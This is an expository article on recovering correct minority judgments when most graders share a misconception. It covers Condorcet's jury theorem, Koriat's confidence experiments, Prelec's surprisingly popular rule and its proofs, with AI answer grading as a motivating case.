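# Recovering correct minority judgments when most graders share the same misconception

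## Why a larger panel does not correct a shared misconception

Groups settle many factual questions by majority vote, but the majority is wrong when most voters hold the same false belief. The usual argument for voting is that people make different mistakes, so the wrong votes are scattered and the most common answer has a good chance of being right. When most voters share a misconception, they choose the same wrong answer, and adding voters from the same population only makes that answer more certain to win. Recovering a correct minority judgment means finding the right answer when the people who know it have been outvoted.

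The standard example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked groups at MIT and Princeton this question and similar ones about the other states. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. About twice as many MIT students answered yes as no, according to figures from McCoy's group in the blog post *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* (2019). Prelec and colleagues suggest that most respondents recall only that Philadelphia is a large, historically important city and conclude that it must be the capital. Those who answer no probably also know that Harrisburg is the capital.

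The majority's rule of thumb is reasonable. Someone who knows of Columbia only as a big city in South Carolina will guess that it is the state capital, and will be right, as most respondents were. But the same cue fails for another state, and a person relying on it cannot tell the two cases apart.

A false belief held by most of a panel is a *shared misconception*, and the members who know better are the *informed minority*. The psychologist Asher Koriat calls a question *consensually wrong* when most respondents choose the same wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues blame such errors on the voting method rather than the panel, because any large panel will include some people who know the right answer. For example, some will know that the capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg. McCoy made the same point in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, arguing that with the right method, the crowd often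 turns out to know the answer even when the majority gets it wrong.

A shared misconception becomes a serious problem when the correct answer can't be looked up. Suppose an AI system has answered several hundred expert-level questions in organic chemistry or tax law, and its developer needs to know which answers are correct. The few specialists who could judge them have no time, and no quick experiment would settle the questions. The developer therefore recruits a panel of moderately qualified *graders*, people or models that judge which answer is correct, and accepts their most common verdict. If the graders learned the subject from the same textbooks, they may also have learned the same simplifications. Language models used as graders can also share errors. The developer then can't tell from a firm majority whether the graders know the answer or share a misconception.

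### Condorcet's theorem, in both directions

The mathematical case for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published it in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number *n* of graders. Each grader is right with the same probability *p*, and one grader's being right or wrong has no bearing on the chances of the others. If *p* is greater than one half, the probability that the majority is right rises as the panel grows, and it approaches certainty. Written out, that probability is

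$$P_n(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly *k* graders are right, and the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) works through the smallest case, three jurors who are each right 60% of the time. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 14.4%, and all three are right with probability 21.6%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. That probability rises to about 75% with 11 graders, 84.6% with 25 and about 98% with 101.

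If each grader is instead right 40% of the time, every figure becomes its complement, because the formula is symmetrical. The majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 graders and about 2% of the time with 101. A single grader is then the best panel, and each enlargement makes the majority less accurate.

Adding two graders to an odd panel shows why the effect of a larger panel reverses when *p*, the probability that a grader is right, crosses one half. The new graders can change the verdict only if the existing panel is split by one vote and they both vote for the trailing answer. The probability that they correct a narrow wrong majority is proportional to (1 − *p*)*p*², and the probability that they overturn a narrow right majority is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)². When *p* is 0.6, these expressions equal 0.144 and 0.096, so the new graders correct more verdicts than they spoil. When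 *p* is 0.4, the values are swapped, and they spoil more than they correct.

Pierre-Simon Laplace described this problem in 1814 in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He considered an assembly voting on a question where the truth contradicts an established prejudice, so that each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. He wrote that the majority will probably be wrong, and that there is more reason to fear this when the assembly is larger.

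### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The mechanism is easier to see in numerical estimates than in votes. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* recounts a 1987 study in which 56 students guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar. The jar held 850, the average guess was 871, and only one student came closer than the average. The average was accurate because the high and low errors largely cancelled. If the jar had contained a false bottom that nobody noticed, everyone would have included beans that were not there in their guesses, and the average would have been too high however many students took part.

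In symbols, let each guess equal the truth plus an error *b* that everyone makes and a personal error that averages zero, with variance σ². If the personal errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of *n* guesses is

$$b^{2}+\frac{\sigma^{2}}{n}$$

Increasing the panel from 10 guessers to 1,000 divides the second term, the random error, by a hundred, but leaves the first term, the shared error, unchanged.

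When a question has several options, a large panel can pick the wrong answer if its errors concentrate on one option, even if individual accuracy stays the same. Suppose a multiple-choice question has one right answer and three wrong ones, which test-writers call *distractors*. If 40% of graders choose the right answer and 20% choose each distractor, a large panel will pick the right answer, although most of its members are wrong. If 50% instead choose one particular distractor, the panel will pick that distractor, even though 40% still choose the right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) credits List and Goodin with the result that the most popular answer in a large panel of independent graders will be right if each grader is more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one.

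Preventing graders from conferring or seeing one another's verdicts does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the assumption that it does as a tempting mistake. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but two people who have never met can still both go wrong because they saw the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked under the same bad conditions, such as noise or heat. Learning that one of them erred should therefore make it seem more likely that the other did too.

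A larger panel helps only when each new member brings new evidence. The encyclopedia gives the example of doctors who each run their own test on the same patient. Even then, the tests must not share a weakness. If something in the patient's physiology distorts the result of one test, it distorts them all. A grader who reads the same AI answer with the same background as the previous grader mostly adds another interpretation of the same information.

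### A mixed set of questions

Real sets of questions are neither all easy nor all treacherous. Suppose that on 85% of the questions each grader is right with probability 0.7, and that on the other 15%, where a misconception is widespread, each is right with probability 0.3. Within each kind the graders err independently. A single grader scores 64% overall. The binomial sum gives the rest:

| Graders | Majority right on the 85% | Majority right on the 15% | Majority right overall |
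|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 64% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% | 69.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 79.5% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 83.8% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% | 85.0% |

As the panel grows, its accuracy rises towards 85% and then levels off. A panel of 25 graders achieves nearly all of the possible gain, and the thousandth grader adds no measurable improvement. Larger panels also lose the few correct answers that smaller panels reach by luck on questions where most graders share the misconception. A single grader gets 30% of these questions right, while 101 graders voting together get almost none.

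A developer who overlooked the mixture would greatly overestimate the accuracy of a large panel. Suppose she measured her graders' average accuracy, correctly found it was 64%, and put it into Condorcet's formula. She would expect a panel of 101 to be right more than 99% of the time. The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes that graders err independently, and their errors cluster on particular questions.

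Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a jury theorem of this kind. They argue that Condorcet's independence assumption is notoriously false and leads to the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the solution is to group cases by their common causes, so that the remaining errors are independent within each type of case. But grouping cases finely enough to secure independence exposes some types in which people are wrong more often than right. The theorem therefore assumes less about competence than Condorcet did. It requires a competence of 0.7 to be at least as common as one of 0.3, 0.6 at least as common as 0.4, and so on for every such pair. Under that condition, larger panels do at least as well as smaller ones, and their accuracy approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the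 share in which they favour neither side. In the example above, that limit is 85%.

If the treacherous questions made up more than half of the set, with the same accuracies of 0.7 and 0.3, overall accuracy would fall as the panel grew. The 15% figure is only an illustration. A general-knowledge quiz might contain a smaller share of treacherous questions, and a set written to defeat moderately qualified people could well contain a larger one. A developer cannot find out how many there are by counting the graders' votes.

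This is because the votes look alike. In a large panel, the split settles near 70 to 30 both on questions where the majority is right and on questions where it is wrong. A wider margin doesn't help much either. If the set is mixed as above and either answer is equally likely to be correct, an 8–3 verdict from 11 graders is right about 84% of the time, and a unanimous verdict 85%.

Laplace's treatment of criminal trials shows how much the usual trust in unanimity depends on an assumption about the jurors' accuracy. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he calculated that when twelve jurors all vote to condemn, the chance of error is only 1 in 8,192. He assumed that a juror's probability of being right lies between one half and one. If it could lie anywhere between zero and one, with every value equally likely, and if guilt and innocence were equally likely at the outset, the chance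 of error would be one half, because the twelve would be as likely to agree on the wrong verdict as on the right one. Laplace added that unanimity is strong evidence provided that passions or ordinary prejudices do not affect all the judges at once.

### The basic voting rules

The *majority vote* chooses the answer that more than half of the graders give. With more than two options, the most common answer wins.

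In a *confidence-weighted vote*, each grader also states how likely their answer is to be right, and each answer counts in proportion to that confidence. If three graders say "yes" at 60% confidence and two say "no" at 95%, "yes" wins the majority vote 3 to 2, but "no" wins the weighted vote 1.90 to 1.80.

The *maximum-confidence rule* chooses the answer whose supporters are the most confident on average, regardless of how many votes it receives. In a pair, this is the more confident member's answer.

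Both confidence rules can recover an informed minority's answer, but only if the minority is sufficiently more confident than the majority. On the Philadelphia question, yes-voters and no-voters reported roughly equal confidence, so the weighted vote still favored the wrong answer. Prelec told Scientific American that confidence doesn't capture whether people think their information is common knowledge or theirs alone. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital and someone who knows only that Philadelphia is big may both feel 80% sure, but only the first has reason to expect most people to disagree.

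A grader states that expectation as a *meta-prediction*, an estimate of how the other graders will answer, usually given as a percentage for each option. *The First Derivative of the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that the MIT students estimated, on average, that 23% of people would answer no to the Philadelphia question, and 33% did. The correct answer, no, lost the vote but received a larger share than the students had predicted, and Prelec and his colleagues' surprisingly popular rule uses that difference.

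## Psychology experiments on confidence and agreement

On the Philadelphia question, those who answered yes and those who answered no were about equally confident, so weighting the votes by confidence did not help. Asher Koriat of the University of Haifa found that when most people choose the wrong answer, they tend to be slightly more confident than the few who choose the right one. He found this across many kinds of question.

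Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, traces the finding to a puzzle from 1975. He had asked people to match pairs of opposites from languages they did not know with their English equivalents, for example to say which of *chou* and *mei* means "beautiful" and which "ugly". They were right 58% of the time, a little better than chance. More surprisingly, although they had no memory of the words to check their guesses against, their accuracy rose with their confidence, from 54% when they were guessing wildly to 66% when they thought they were reasonably likely to be right.

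Koriat suspected that confidence depended on whatever made an answer attractive to most people, and that it seemed to track the truth only because most people were right. To test this, he added many word pairs that most people get wrong in a 1976 experiment. On those pairs, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their correct ones.

### The general-knowledge study

For the 2008 study, Koriat gave 41 psychology students 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. After each choice, the student estimated the chance that it was right, from 50% for a guess to 100%. Koriat had collected misleading questions from earlier research and run pretests to make sure the set included enough questions that most students would get wrong.

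He classified a question as consensually correct or consensually wrong only if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer, a majority that guessing would rarely produce. Thirty-five questions were consensually correct, 13 were consensually wrong and 57 were neither.

He measured the link between confidence and accuracy with a statistic called gamma. Take every pair of questions of which a student answered one correctly and one incorrectly, leaving out pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the share of pairs in which the student was more confident in the correct answer, minus the share in which the student was more confident in the wrong one. The averages across students were:

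| Type of question | Number | Gamma |
|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct | 35 | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | +0.04 |
| Consensually wrong | 13 | −0.24 |
| All questions | 105 | +0.24 |

A gamma of −0.24 means that the wrong answer had the higher confidence in about 62% of the pairs. Koriat calls the pattern in the rows above the bottom one the *consensuality principle*: confidence in an answer goes with how many other people choose it, rather than with whether it is correct. A reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that confidence is a modest but useful guide to the truth.

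The reversal was real but small. Koriat matched the 13 consensually wrong questions with 13 consensually correct ones that had majorities of similar size. Students who chose the majority answer were 15.8 percentage points more confident than those who didn't on the consensually correct questions, but only 4.8 points more confident on the consensually wrong ones, possibly because some of the students who disagreed with a wrong majority knew the answer.

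The students had little sense of which questions were misleading. They got 23% of the consensually wrong questions right, yet their average confidence on them was 69%. Koriat split the students into a better and a weaker half, and both showed the same pattern. But the better half scored only 63% overall, against 53% for the weaker half, so we can learn little about real experts from this comparison.

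Speed and consistency, two other signs of a reliable answer, failed in the same way. On consensually wrong questions, students gave the wrong answer faster than the right one. When they retook the whole test after a short break, they were more likely to repeat their wrong answers than their right ones. Timing graders or asking them the same question twice would therefore add support to the misconception.

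### The self-consistency model

*The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) explains these results by how a person reaches an answer. Someone facing a question with two options thinks of a handful of considerations, such as a fact, an association or a hunch, each favouring one option. They come at random from a larger pool that people with similar experience mostly share. The person chooses the option that most of the considerations favour, and feels confident in proportion to how one-sided they were.

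Koriat compares this person to a statistician who draws a small sample and trusts the conclusion more when the observations agree. Agreement within the sample is good evidence that another sample would support the same conclusion. If the pool they are drawn from is misleading, however, another sample will probably be misleading too.

Suppose that 70% of the pool favours the wrong answer and that each person draws seven considerations. Seven is Koriat's rough assumption. People whom he asked to write down their reasons listed about three per question, and he supposed that many other considerations are hard to put into words. The binomial distribution then gives the proportion of people who see each possible split:

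| Split of the seven draws | Answer wrongly | Answer correctly | Share wrong among people with this split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 3 | 22.7% | 9.7% | 70% |
| 5 to 2 | 31.8% | 2.5% | 93% |
| 6 to 1 | 24.7% | 0.4% | 98.6% |
| 7 to 0 | 8.2% | 0.02% | 99.7% |
| All | 87.4% | 12.6% | 87.4% |

Each person in effect takes a majority vote among seven considerations, so Condorcet's formula applies to individual judgments. Here the vote amplifies error, because 70% of the pool is misleading but 87% of people answer wrongly. Those people are also more confident. On average, 5.2 of their seven considerations agree, compared with 4.3 for people who answer correctly. Weighting each person's answer by that agreement raises the wrong answer's share from 87.4% to 89.5%.

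If 70% of the pool favoured the right answer instead, the two middle columns would swap. Someone who saw only the votes and confidence ratings could not tell the two cases apart. Prelec and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind.

Koriat checked the model against the 2008 answers. Confidence in the majority answer rose with the size of the majority (a correlation of 0.51), while confidence in the minority answer hardly changed (0.08), much as the model predicts. The majority was more confident on 78 questions, but the minority was more confident on 26.

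The model also leaves out the minority who know the answer. In the model, everyone draws from the same pool, so people who get a misleading question right are just lucky in their draws. But some people name Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania because they have learned that it is.

### Lines, shapes and sixteen experiments

Mistakes about general knowledge might arise because people lack the relevant facts, but in a perceptual task everything they need is on the screen. Koriat (2011), in *Subjective Confidence in Perceptual Judgments*, showed 39 students 40 pairs of irregular lines and asked which line in each pair was longer. He chose the pairs after a trial run so that some would fool most people.

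The students judged every pair five times. When a student's answers to a pair varied, they were more confident when they gave their usual answer (62.7 on a scale from 0 to 100) than when they gave the other one (59.0). This fits the idea that people draw a fresh sample of considerations each time they judge a pair.

In a second experiment, 41 students compared the areas of 40 pairs of shapes. Koriat (2018) reports in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* that most people were wrong on 8 of the line pairs and 15 of the shape pairs. Participants were again more confident in the right answer on pairs that most people judged correctly, and more confident in the wrong answer on pairs that most people misjudged. The effect persisted when participants bet money on their answers, and they lost money by betting heavily on wrong choices.

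The 2018 paper brings together 16 experiments on tasks including foreign words, general knowledge, lines, shapes, geography, memory for words and sentences, and predictions of what other people would prefer or believe. The same reversal appeared in all 16. But in the last two, people were right about 56% or 57% of the time even on the misleading items, so those items were not consensually wrong.

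Five of the experiments came from other laboratories, whose researchers explain the reversal differently from Koriat. Brewer and Sampaio propose that people trust signs such as a vivid image or a complete recollection, which can also accompany false memories. Roediger and DeSoto attribute the reversal to the overlap between a misleading word and the words a person studied. Koriat does not try to decide between these accounts and his own self-consistency model, so the reversal is better established than the model.

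He also ran a new experiment with 120 students and analysed 124 questions from five tasks. The majority answer was correct on half of the questions and wrong on the other half. Gamma was +0.29 where the majority was correct and −0.21 where it was wrong. Average confidence was almost identical on the two sets, at 70.0% and 69.8%, so it would not have identified the misleading questions.

Gamma compares one person's answers to different questions, but a grading panel has to compare different people's answers to the same question. Koriat also made that comparison and found that, on the consensually wrong questions, people who chose the wrong answer were more confident on average (70.8%) than those who chose the right one (66.6%). Both the confidence-weighted vote and the maximum-confidence rule would therefore tend to pick the wrong answer.

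When votes are weighted by confidence on a scale from 50% to 100%, one person's vote can count at most twice as much as another's. A minority of less than a third will therefore lose even if all its members are certain and everyone else is guessing.

Some people in the minority know the answer. One question that most participants in the 2008 study got wrong asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. A participant told Koriat afterwards that he knew it was Canberra because he had lived there for most of his life. Koriat accepts that such people may be especially confident, but his data included too few of them to reverse the averages.

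A question can also mislead one group and not another. When Koriat reused 56 of the general-knowledge questions in the new experiment, only 75% stayed in the same class. A developer therefore could not safely assume that a question labeled misleading for one panel would mislead every later panel.

### Taking the more confident member's answer

If confidence follows agreement, a pair that relies on its more confident member should do better on questions most people answer correctly and worse on questions most people get wrong. Koriat tested this in 2012 with simulated pairs, a study he describes in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Koriat, 2015). He tested people alone, paired those with similar accuracy, and rescaled their confidence ratings so that habitually confident people would not dominate. For each question, he used the more confident member's answer as the pair's answer.

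This rule beat the better member of the pair on consensually correct questions but did worse than the worse member on consensually wrong ones, where the best policy was to take the *less* confident member's answer. Using that policy requires already knowing which questions are consensually wrong.

Real pairs might correct each other by talking. For the 2015 paper, Koriat ran two experiments with 40 pairs of students each, one on line lengths and one on geography. The geography statements included "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which is false although many people believe it. Students judged the statements alone, then agreed on joint answers, then judged them alone again. Their accuracy was:

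| Type of question | Alone, before | Together | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensually correct (14) | 79.5% | 88.8% | 83.0% |
| Consensually wrong (7) | 34.1% | 21.1% | 25.7% |

On the misleading statements, discussion made the students less accurate and more confident. Part of this effect remained when they answered alone again. In the line experiment, discussion also helped on pairs that most people judged correctly and hurt on pairs that most judged incorrectly.

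Taking the more confident member's answer was less effective for these real pairs than for the matched pairs of 2012. Across both experiments, it was more accurate than the average individual on consensually correct questions, but not more accurate than the better member, who was right 86.5% of the time. On consensually wrong questions, it reduced accuracy from 33.8% to 30.8%. Koriat suggests that it was less effective than in 2012 because he had not matched the real partners for accuracy and confidence. The 2012 advantage over the better member may therefore not apply to ordinary panels.

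Confidence was not the only influence on the real pairs. When partners disagreed, they adopted the more confident member's answer in only 58% of cases in the line experiment and 65% in the geography experiment. The arguments they exchanged probably mattered too, and on questions that most people got wrong, those arguments were mostly for the wrong answer.

Discussion can work better when someone can demonstrate the right answer. Koriat cites experiments by Trouche and colleagues (2014) on reasoning problems, in which groups tended to adopt a correct answer once a member had found it, even if that member was less confident than the others. Discussion may therefore help more with a mathematical proof that graders can follow than with a judgment that depends on remembered facts, as in the geography experiment.

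### How common consensually wrong questions are

Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists who study how people adapt to their surroundings object that researchers often pick misleading questions on purpose. People learn which cues work in everyday life, so those cues should usually lead them to the right answer. A fair test would draw questions at random from a defined class, such as all comparisons of the populations of two European countries.

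The figures Koriat collected support part of this objection. In three experiments by Gigerenzer's group and by Peter Juslin, people answered 53% to 63% of informally chosen questions correctly, but 72% to 76% of representative ones. In two of Koriat's studies with random country comparisons, accuracy was 78% and 80%. He agrees that questions most people get wrong are relatively rare and hard to collect.

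He replies that representative samples cannot show why confidence correlates with accuracy. If the majority is right on nearly every question, confidence that follows the majority looks the same as confidence that follows the truth. Researchers need misleading questions to separate the two, even if such questions are unusual. People also sometimes meet them outside the laboratory.

People's average accuracy on a set of questions does not determine what share of the questions are consensually wrong, meaning that most people answer them incorrectly. An average of 75% could come from a set with no such questions or from one in which they make up almost half. If people reached that average by getting 85% right on consensually correct questions and 30% right on consensually wrong ones, about 18% of the questions would be consensually wrong.

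Some of the 16 experiments give direct counts of the items that most participants got wrong. When Koriat asked people to predict what most others would prefer or believe, he did not look for misleading items. Most participants predicted wrongly on 10 of 60 items about preferences (17%), 4 of 60 about social beliefs (7%) and 4 of 50 about social attitudes (8%). These items were not random samples, and they tested knowledge of other people rather than knowledge of a subject. In the 2008 study, Koriat classed 13 of 105 questions (12%) as consensually wrong, but he had searched for misleading questions and counted only those with a clear wrong majority.

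None of these counts comes from specialists answering expert-level questions. The share of consensually wrong questions could well be higher there, because people who write difficult tests discard questions that most respondents answer correctly. If 10% of a large pool of questions were consensually wrong and the writers discarded half of the others as too easy, the share in the finished test would be 18%.

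## What can be proved about votes, confidence and predictions

In Koriat's experiments, votes and confidence ratings looked much the same whether the majority was right or wrong. Prelec and colleagues proved that even graders who reason perfectly and report honestly can produce identical votes and confidence ratings on two questions with different correct answers. They also proved that each grader's prediction of the vote can be used to distinguish the two questions, but the proof assumes conditions that real panels may not meet.

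### The two-world model

The model treats a yes-or-no question as a choice between two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and in the other it is not. Before considering their own evidence, all graders agree on how probable each world is. Economists call these shared probabilities a *common prior*. The prior represents what everybody knows, such as that Philadelphia is a large city.

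Each grader then receives one piece of private evidence, like the result of tossing a biased coin. The coin comes up "yes" more often in the world where yes is correct. Graders know how often it does so in each world, but they see only their own toss. They use Bayes' rule to revise the prior in light of that toss, then vote for the answer they now find more likely. Within each world, the graders' tosses are independent.

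Prelec and colleagues invented numbers for the questions about Philadelphia and Columbia, South Carolina, to show what votes and confidence can hide. For Philadelphia, the prior probability of yes is 7/12, and the share of graders who vote yes is 20/21 if yes is correct and 2/3 if no is correct. For Columbia, the prior probability is 1/3, and the shares are 2/3 and 1/6, respectively.

The correct answer for Philadelphia is no, so 2/3 of a large panel votes yes. The correct answer for Columbia is yes, so again 2/3 votes yes. By Bayes' rule, a yes voter's confidence on the Philadelphia question is

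$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}=\frac{2}{3}$$

The same calculation gives people who vote no a confidence of 5/6. On the Columbia question, people who vote yes again have a confidence of 2/3, and those who vote no have a confidence of 5/6. The two questions therefore produce identical sets of ballots, although the majority is wrong on one and right on the other.

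Any voting rule that uses only these ballots must give the same answer to both questions, so it must get one wrong. The majority vote gives yes both times. So does the confidence-weighted vote, because yes scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44 and no scores 1/3 × 5/6 = 0.28. The maximum-confidence rule gives no both times, so it is right about Philadelphia but wrong about Columbia.

The votes on the two questions look alike but carry different information. On the Philadelphia question, most people would vote yes whether or not yes is correct, so a yes vote is only 1.4 times as likely when yes is correct as when no is. A no vote is seven times as likely when no is correct as when yes is. On the Columbia question, a yes vote is four times as likely when yes is correct, while a no vote is only 2.5 times as likely when no is correct.

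Someone who knew the common prior could work this out from the confidence ratings alone, as Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017) point out in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*. Suppose three independent graders vote, two yes and one no, with the confidences above. Their ballots imply a 29% probability of yes if the prior is 7/12, but 76% if it is 1/3. A developer who collects the ballots doesn't know the prior, because the ballots record only what graders believe after considering their evidence.

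### The impossibility theorem

The Philadelphia and Columbia numbers illustrate a general theorem. Prelec and colleagues showed that no method can deduce the correct answer from votes and probabilities alone, even with an infinite panel and any number of possible answers. For any set of ballots and any chosen answer, one can construct a prior and a pattern of evidence that make that answer correct and produce exactly the same ballots.

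The proof is a recipe for that construction. Sort the graders into groups with the same evidence. Let *f* be a group's share of the panel and *c* the probability it gives to the answer that one wants to make correct. The prior probability of that answer must then be

$$\left(\sum_k \frac{f_k}{c_k}\right)^{-1}$$

and the rest of the model follows from it. In the example, one group has a share of 2/3 and gives yes a probability of 2/3, while the other has a share of 1/3 and gives yes a probability of 1/6. To make yes correct, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, so the prior for yes must be 1/3, and the recipe returns the Columbia model. To make no correct, the sum is 2 + 2/5, so the prior for no must be 5/12, and the recipe returns the Philadelphia model.

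The recipe divides by *c*, so it fails if some group has completely ruled out the chosen answer. In the model, one certain grader is therefore enough to determine the answer, because ideal graders are certain only when their evidence is conclusive. Real graders often feel certain and are wrong, so this exception helps a developer little, but it shows that the theorem leaves some cases open. *Identifiable information structures* (2020) works out when the forecasts of many independent people determine the truth without further knowledge.

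### Why the surprisingly popular answer is correct

How strongly a vote share supports an answer depends on how people would have voted if the correct answer had been different. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) gives the example of an answer that receives 60% of the votes. This may not be strong support, because perhaps 80% of people would have voted for the answer if it had been correct.

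A developer could ask graders what share would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and what share would if it were not. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, doubt that this would work, because people in laboratory experiments struggle to reason through hypothetical cases one at a time. The surprisingly popular rule requires graders to predict only the actual share of yes votes.

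An ideal grader who is unsure which world is real gives a prediction between the two possible vote shares, closer to the one for the world that seems more likely. On the Philadelphia question, yes voters predict 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7. The full set of predictions is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes share predicted by yes voters | 6/7 | 1/2 |
| Yes share predicted by no voters | 5/7 | 1/4 |
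| Average prediction | 17/21 (81%) | 5/12 (42%) |
| Actual yes share | 2/3 (67%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The predictions separate two questions that votes and confidence could not, and the rule picks the correct answer to both.

The general proof for two answers has two steps. Let *v* be the share of graders who vote for the correct answer, and let *w* be the share who would have voted for it if it had been wrong.

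The first step shows that *v* is larger than *w*. People who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than people who vote against it. The prior is a weighted average of the two groups' probabilities, so it lies between them, and learning that a randomly chosen grader voted for the answer raises its probability above the prior. By Bayes' rule, votes for the answer must then be more common when it is correct than when it is incorrect, though they need not form a majority in either case.

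The second step concerns the predictions. A grader who gives the correct answer a probability of *c* predicts that its share will be

$$c\,v+(1-c)\,w \;=\; v-(1-c)(v-w)$$

Each grader's prediction of the correct answer's vote share is below the actual share, *v*, unless the grader is certain. The average prediction is therefore also below *v*, so the correct answer gets more votes than the panel predicted. With only two options, the wrong answer must get fewer than predicted.

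The proof covers graders who vote for whichever answer they find more likely, but also graders who vote "yes" only if they are at least 80% sure, as long as everyone uses the same cutoff. This flexibility matters when the prior is very lopsided. If everyone starts out 90% sure of yes and private evidence moves them only to 80% or 95%, they will all vote yes when they vote for the more likely answer. The vote will be unanimous whichever answer is correct, every grader will predict that, and no answer will be surprisingly popular.

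The second step also holds under some careless predicting. Suppose graders ignore their doubts and predict the vote as if their own answer were certainly correct. On the Philadelphia question, yes voters then predict a yes vote of 20/21 and no voters predict 2/3. The average predicted yes vote is 86%, well above the actual 67%, so the rule still chooses no.

### Questions with more than two answers

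With three or more options, several answers can get more votes than the panel predicted, so this comparison may not identify a single winner. Prelec and colleagues replaced it with a *prediction-normalized vote*. Drazen Prelec and Sebastian Seung had described a similar adjustment in an unpublished 2006 manuscript, *An algorithm that finds truth even if most people are wrong*, which Chen and colleagues cite as a forerunner.

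The idea is to divide each answer's actual share of votes by the share it would get on average across all the possible worlds. That average cannot be observed, but the predictions reveal it. Suppose voters for A expect few votes for B, while voters for B expect many votes for A. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two predictions equals the ratio of how common B votes and A votes are in general. The normalized vote for answer *k* is

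$$V_k=f_k\sum_i\frac{q_{ki}}{q_{ik}}$$

where *f* is the answer's actual share, *q*<sub>ki</sub> is the share that voters for *k* predict for answer *i*, and *q*<sub>ik</sub> is the share that voters for *i* predict for answer *k*. On the Philadelphia question, yes scores 2/3 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.8, and no scores 1/3 × (1 + 5) = 2, so no wins.

The method therefore requires a record of who made each prediction. A developer who recorded only the panel's average prediction for each option could apply the simple rule but not compute these ratios.

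The normalized vote works only if the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. That sounds harmless, but partial knowledge can violate it. Chen and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which graders hold one of three sets of beliefs:

| Graders who vote for | Probability of answer 1 | Probability of answer 2 | Probability of answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
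| Answer 1 | 40% | 21% | 39% |
| Answer 2 | 45% | 54% | 1% |
| Answer 3 | 44% | 6% | 50% |

People who vote for answer 2 have almost ruled out answer 3, so they consider both remaining answers more likely and give answer 1 a higher probability than the people who vote for it do. If answer 1 is correct, the normalized votes are about 0.93 for answer 1, 1.05 for answer 2 and 1.02 for answer 3, so the correct answer comes last. Graders on a multiple-choice test could well hold beliefs like these, since people often reach an answer by ruling out distractors.

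A method that asks graders for more than a vote can recover an answer that nobody votes for. Prelec and colleagues imagine graders trying to identify a coin that is equally likely to be A, B or C. Coin A favours heads by two to one, coin B favours tails by two to one, and coin C is fair. Each grader sees one toss. Those who see heads give A a probability of 4/9 and vote for it, and those who see tails do the same for B. Both groups give C a probability of 1/3, so nobody votes for it. If the coin is C, the votes split evenly between A and B. But if graders also report their toss, their probabilities for all three coins and their predictions of other people's tosses, the analyst can calculate that C is the coin that produces an even split, and must therefore be the answer.

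A specialist's evidence about a tax question does not come labelled as heads or tails, so Chen and colleagues designed a procedure that asks only about probabilities. Every grader states a probability for each answer, and some also estimate the panel's average probability for each answer. An ideal grader's estimate combines the averages that would arise if each answer were the correct one, weighted by that grader's own probabilities. With as many sufficiently different graders as there are answers, one can solve for those averages and see which matches the panel's actual average.

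On the Philadelphia question, yes voters would expect the average probability given to yes to be 59.5%, and no voters would expect 52.4%. Solving the two equations gives an average of 64% if yes is correct and 50% if no is correct. The actual average is 50%, which matches the second case, so the answer is no. The procedure also handles the three-answer example above, given a large panel and accurate reports. In the paper's own test on the prices of 20 digital artworks, the procedure put 12 in the correct half of the price range and the surprisingly popular rule put 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

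### Paying for honest answers

These proofs assume that graders report what they believe. On a controversial question, a grader who wants one option to win could enter a falsely low prediction for it, which would make it look surprisingly popular. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), Prelec described a payment scheme that discourages such tactics and requires no answer key.

As Prelec and colleagues describe the scheme, each person earns one score for predicting the vote accurately and another for their answer. The score for an answer is

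$$\log\frac{\text{actual share of votes}}{\text{predicted share of votes}}$$

An answer therefore earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted, and a negative one if it is less common.

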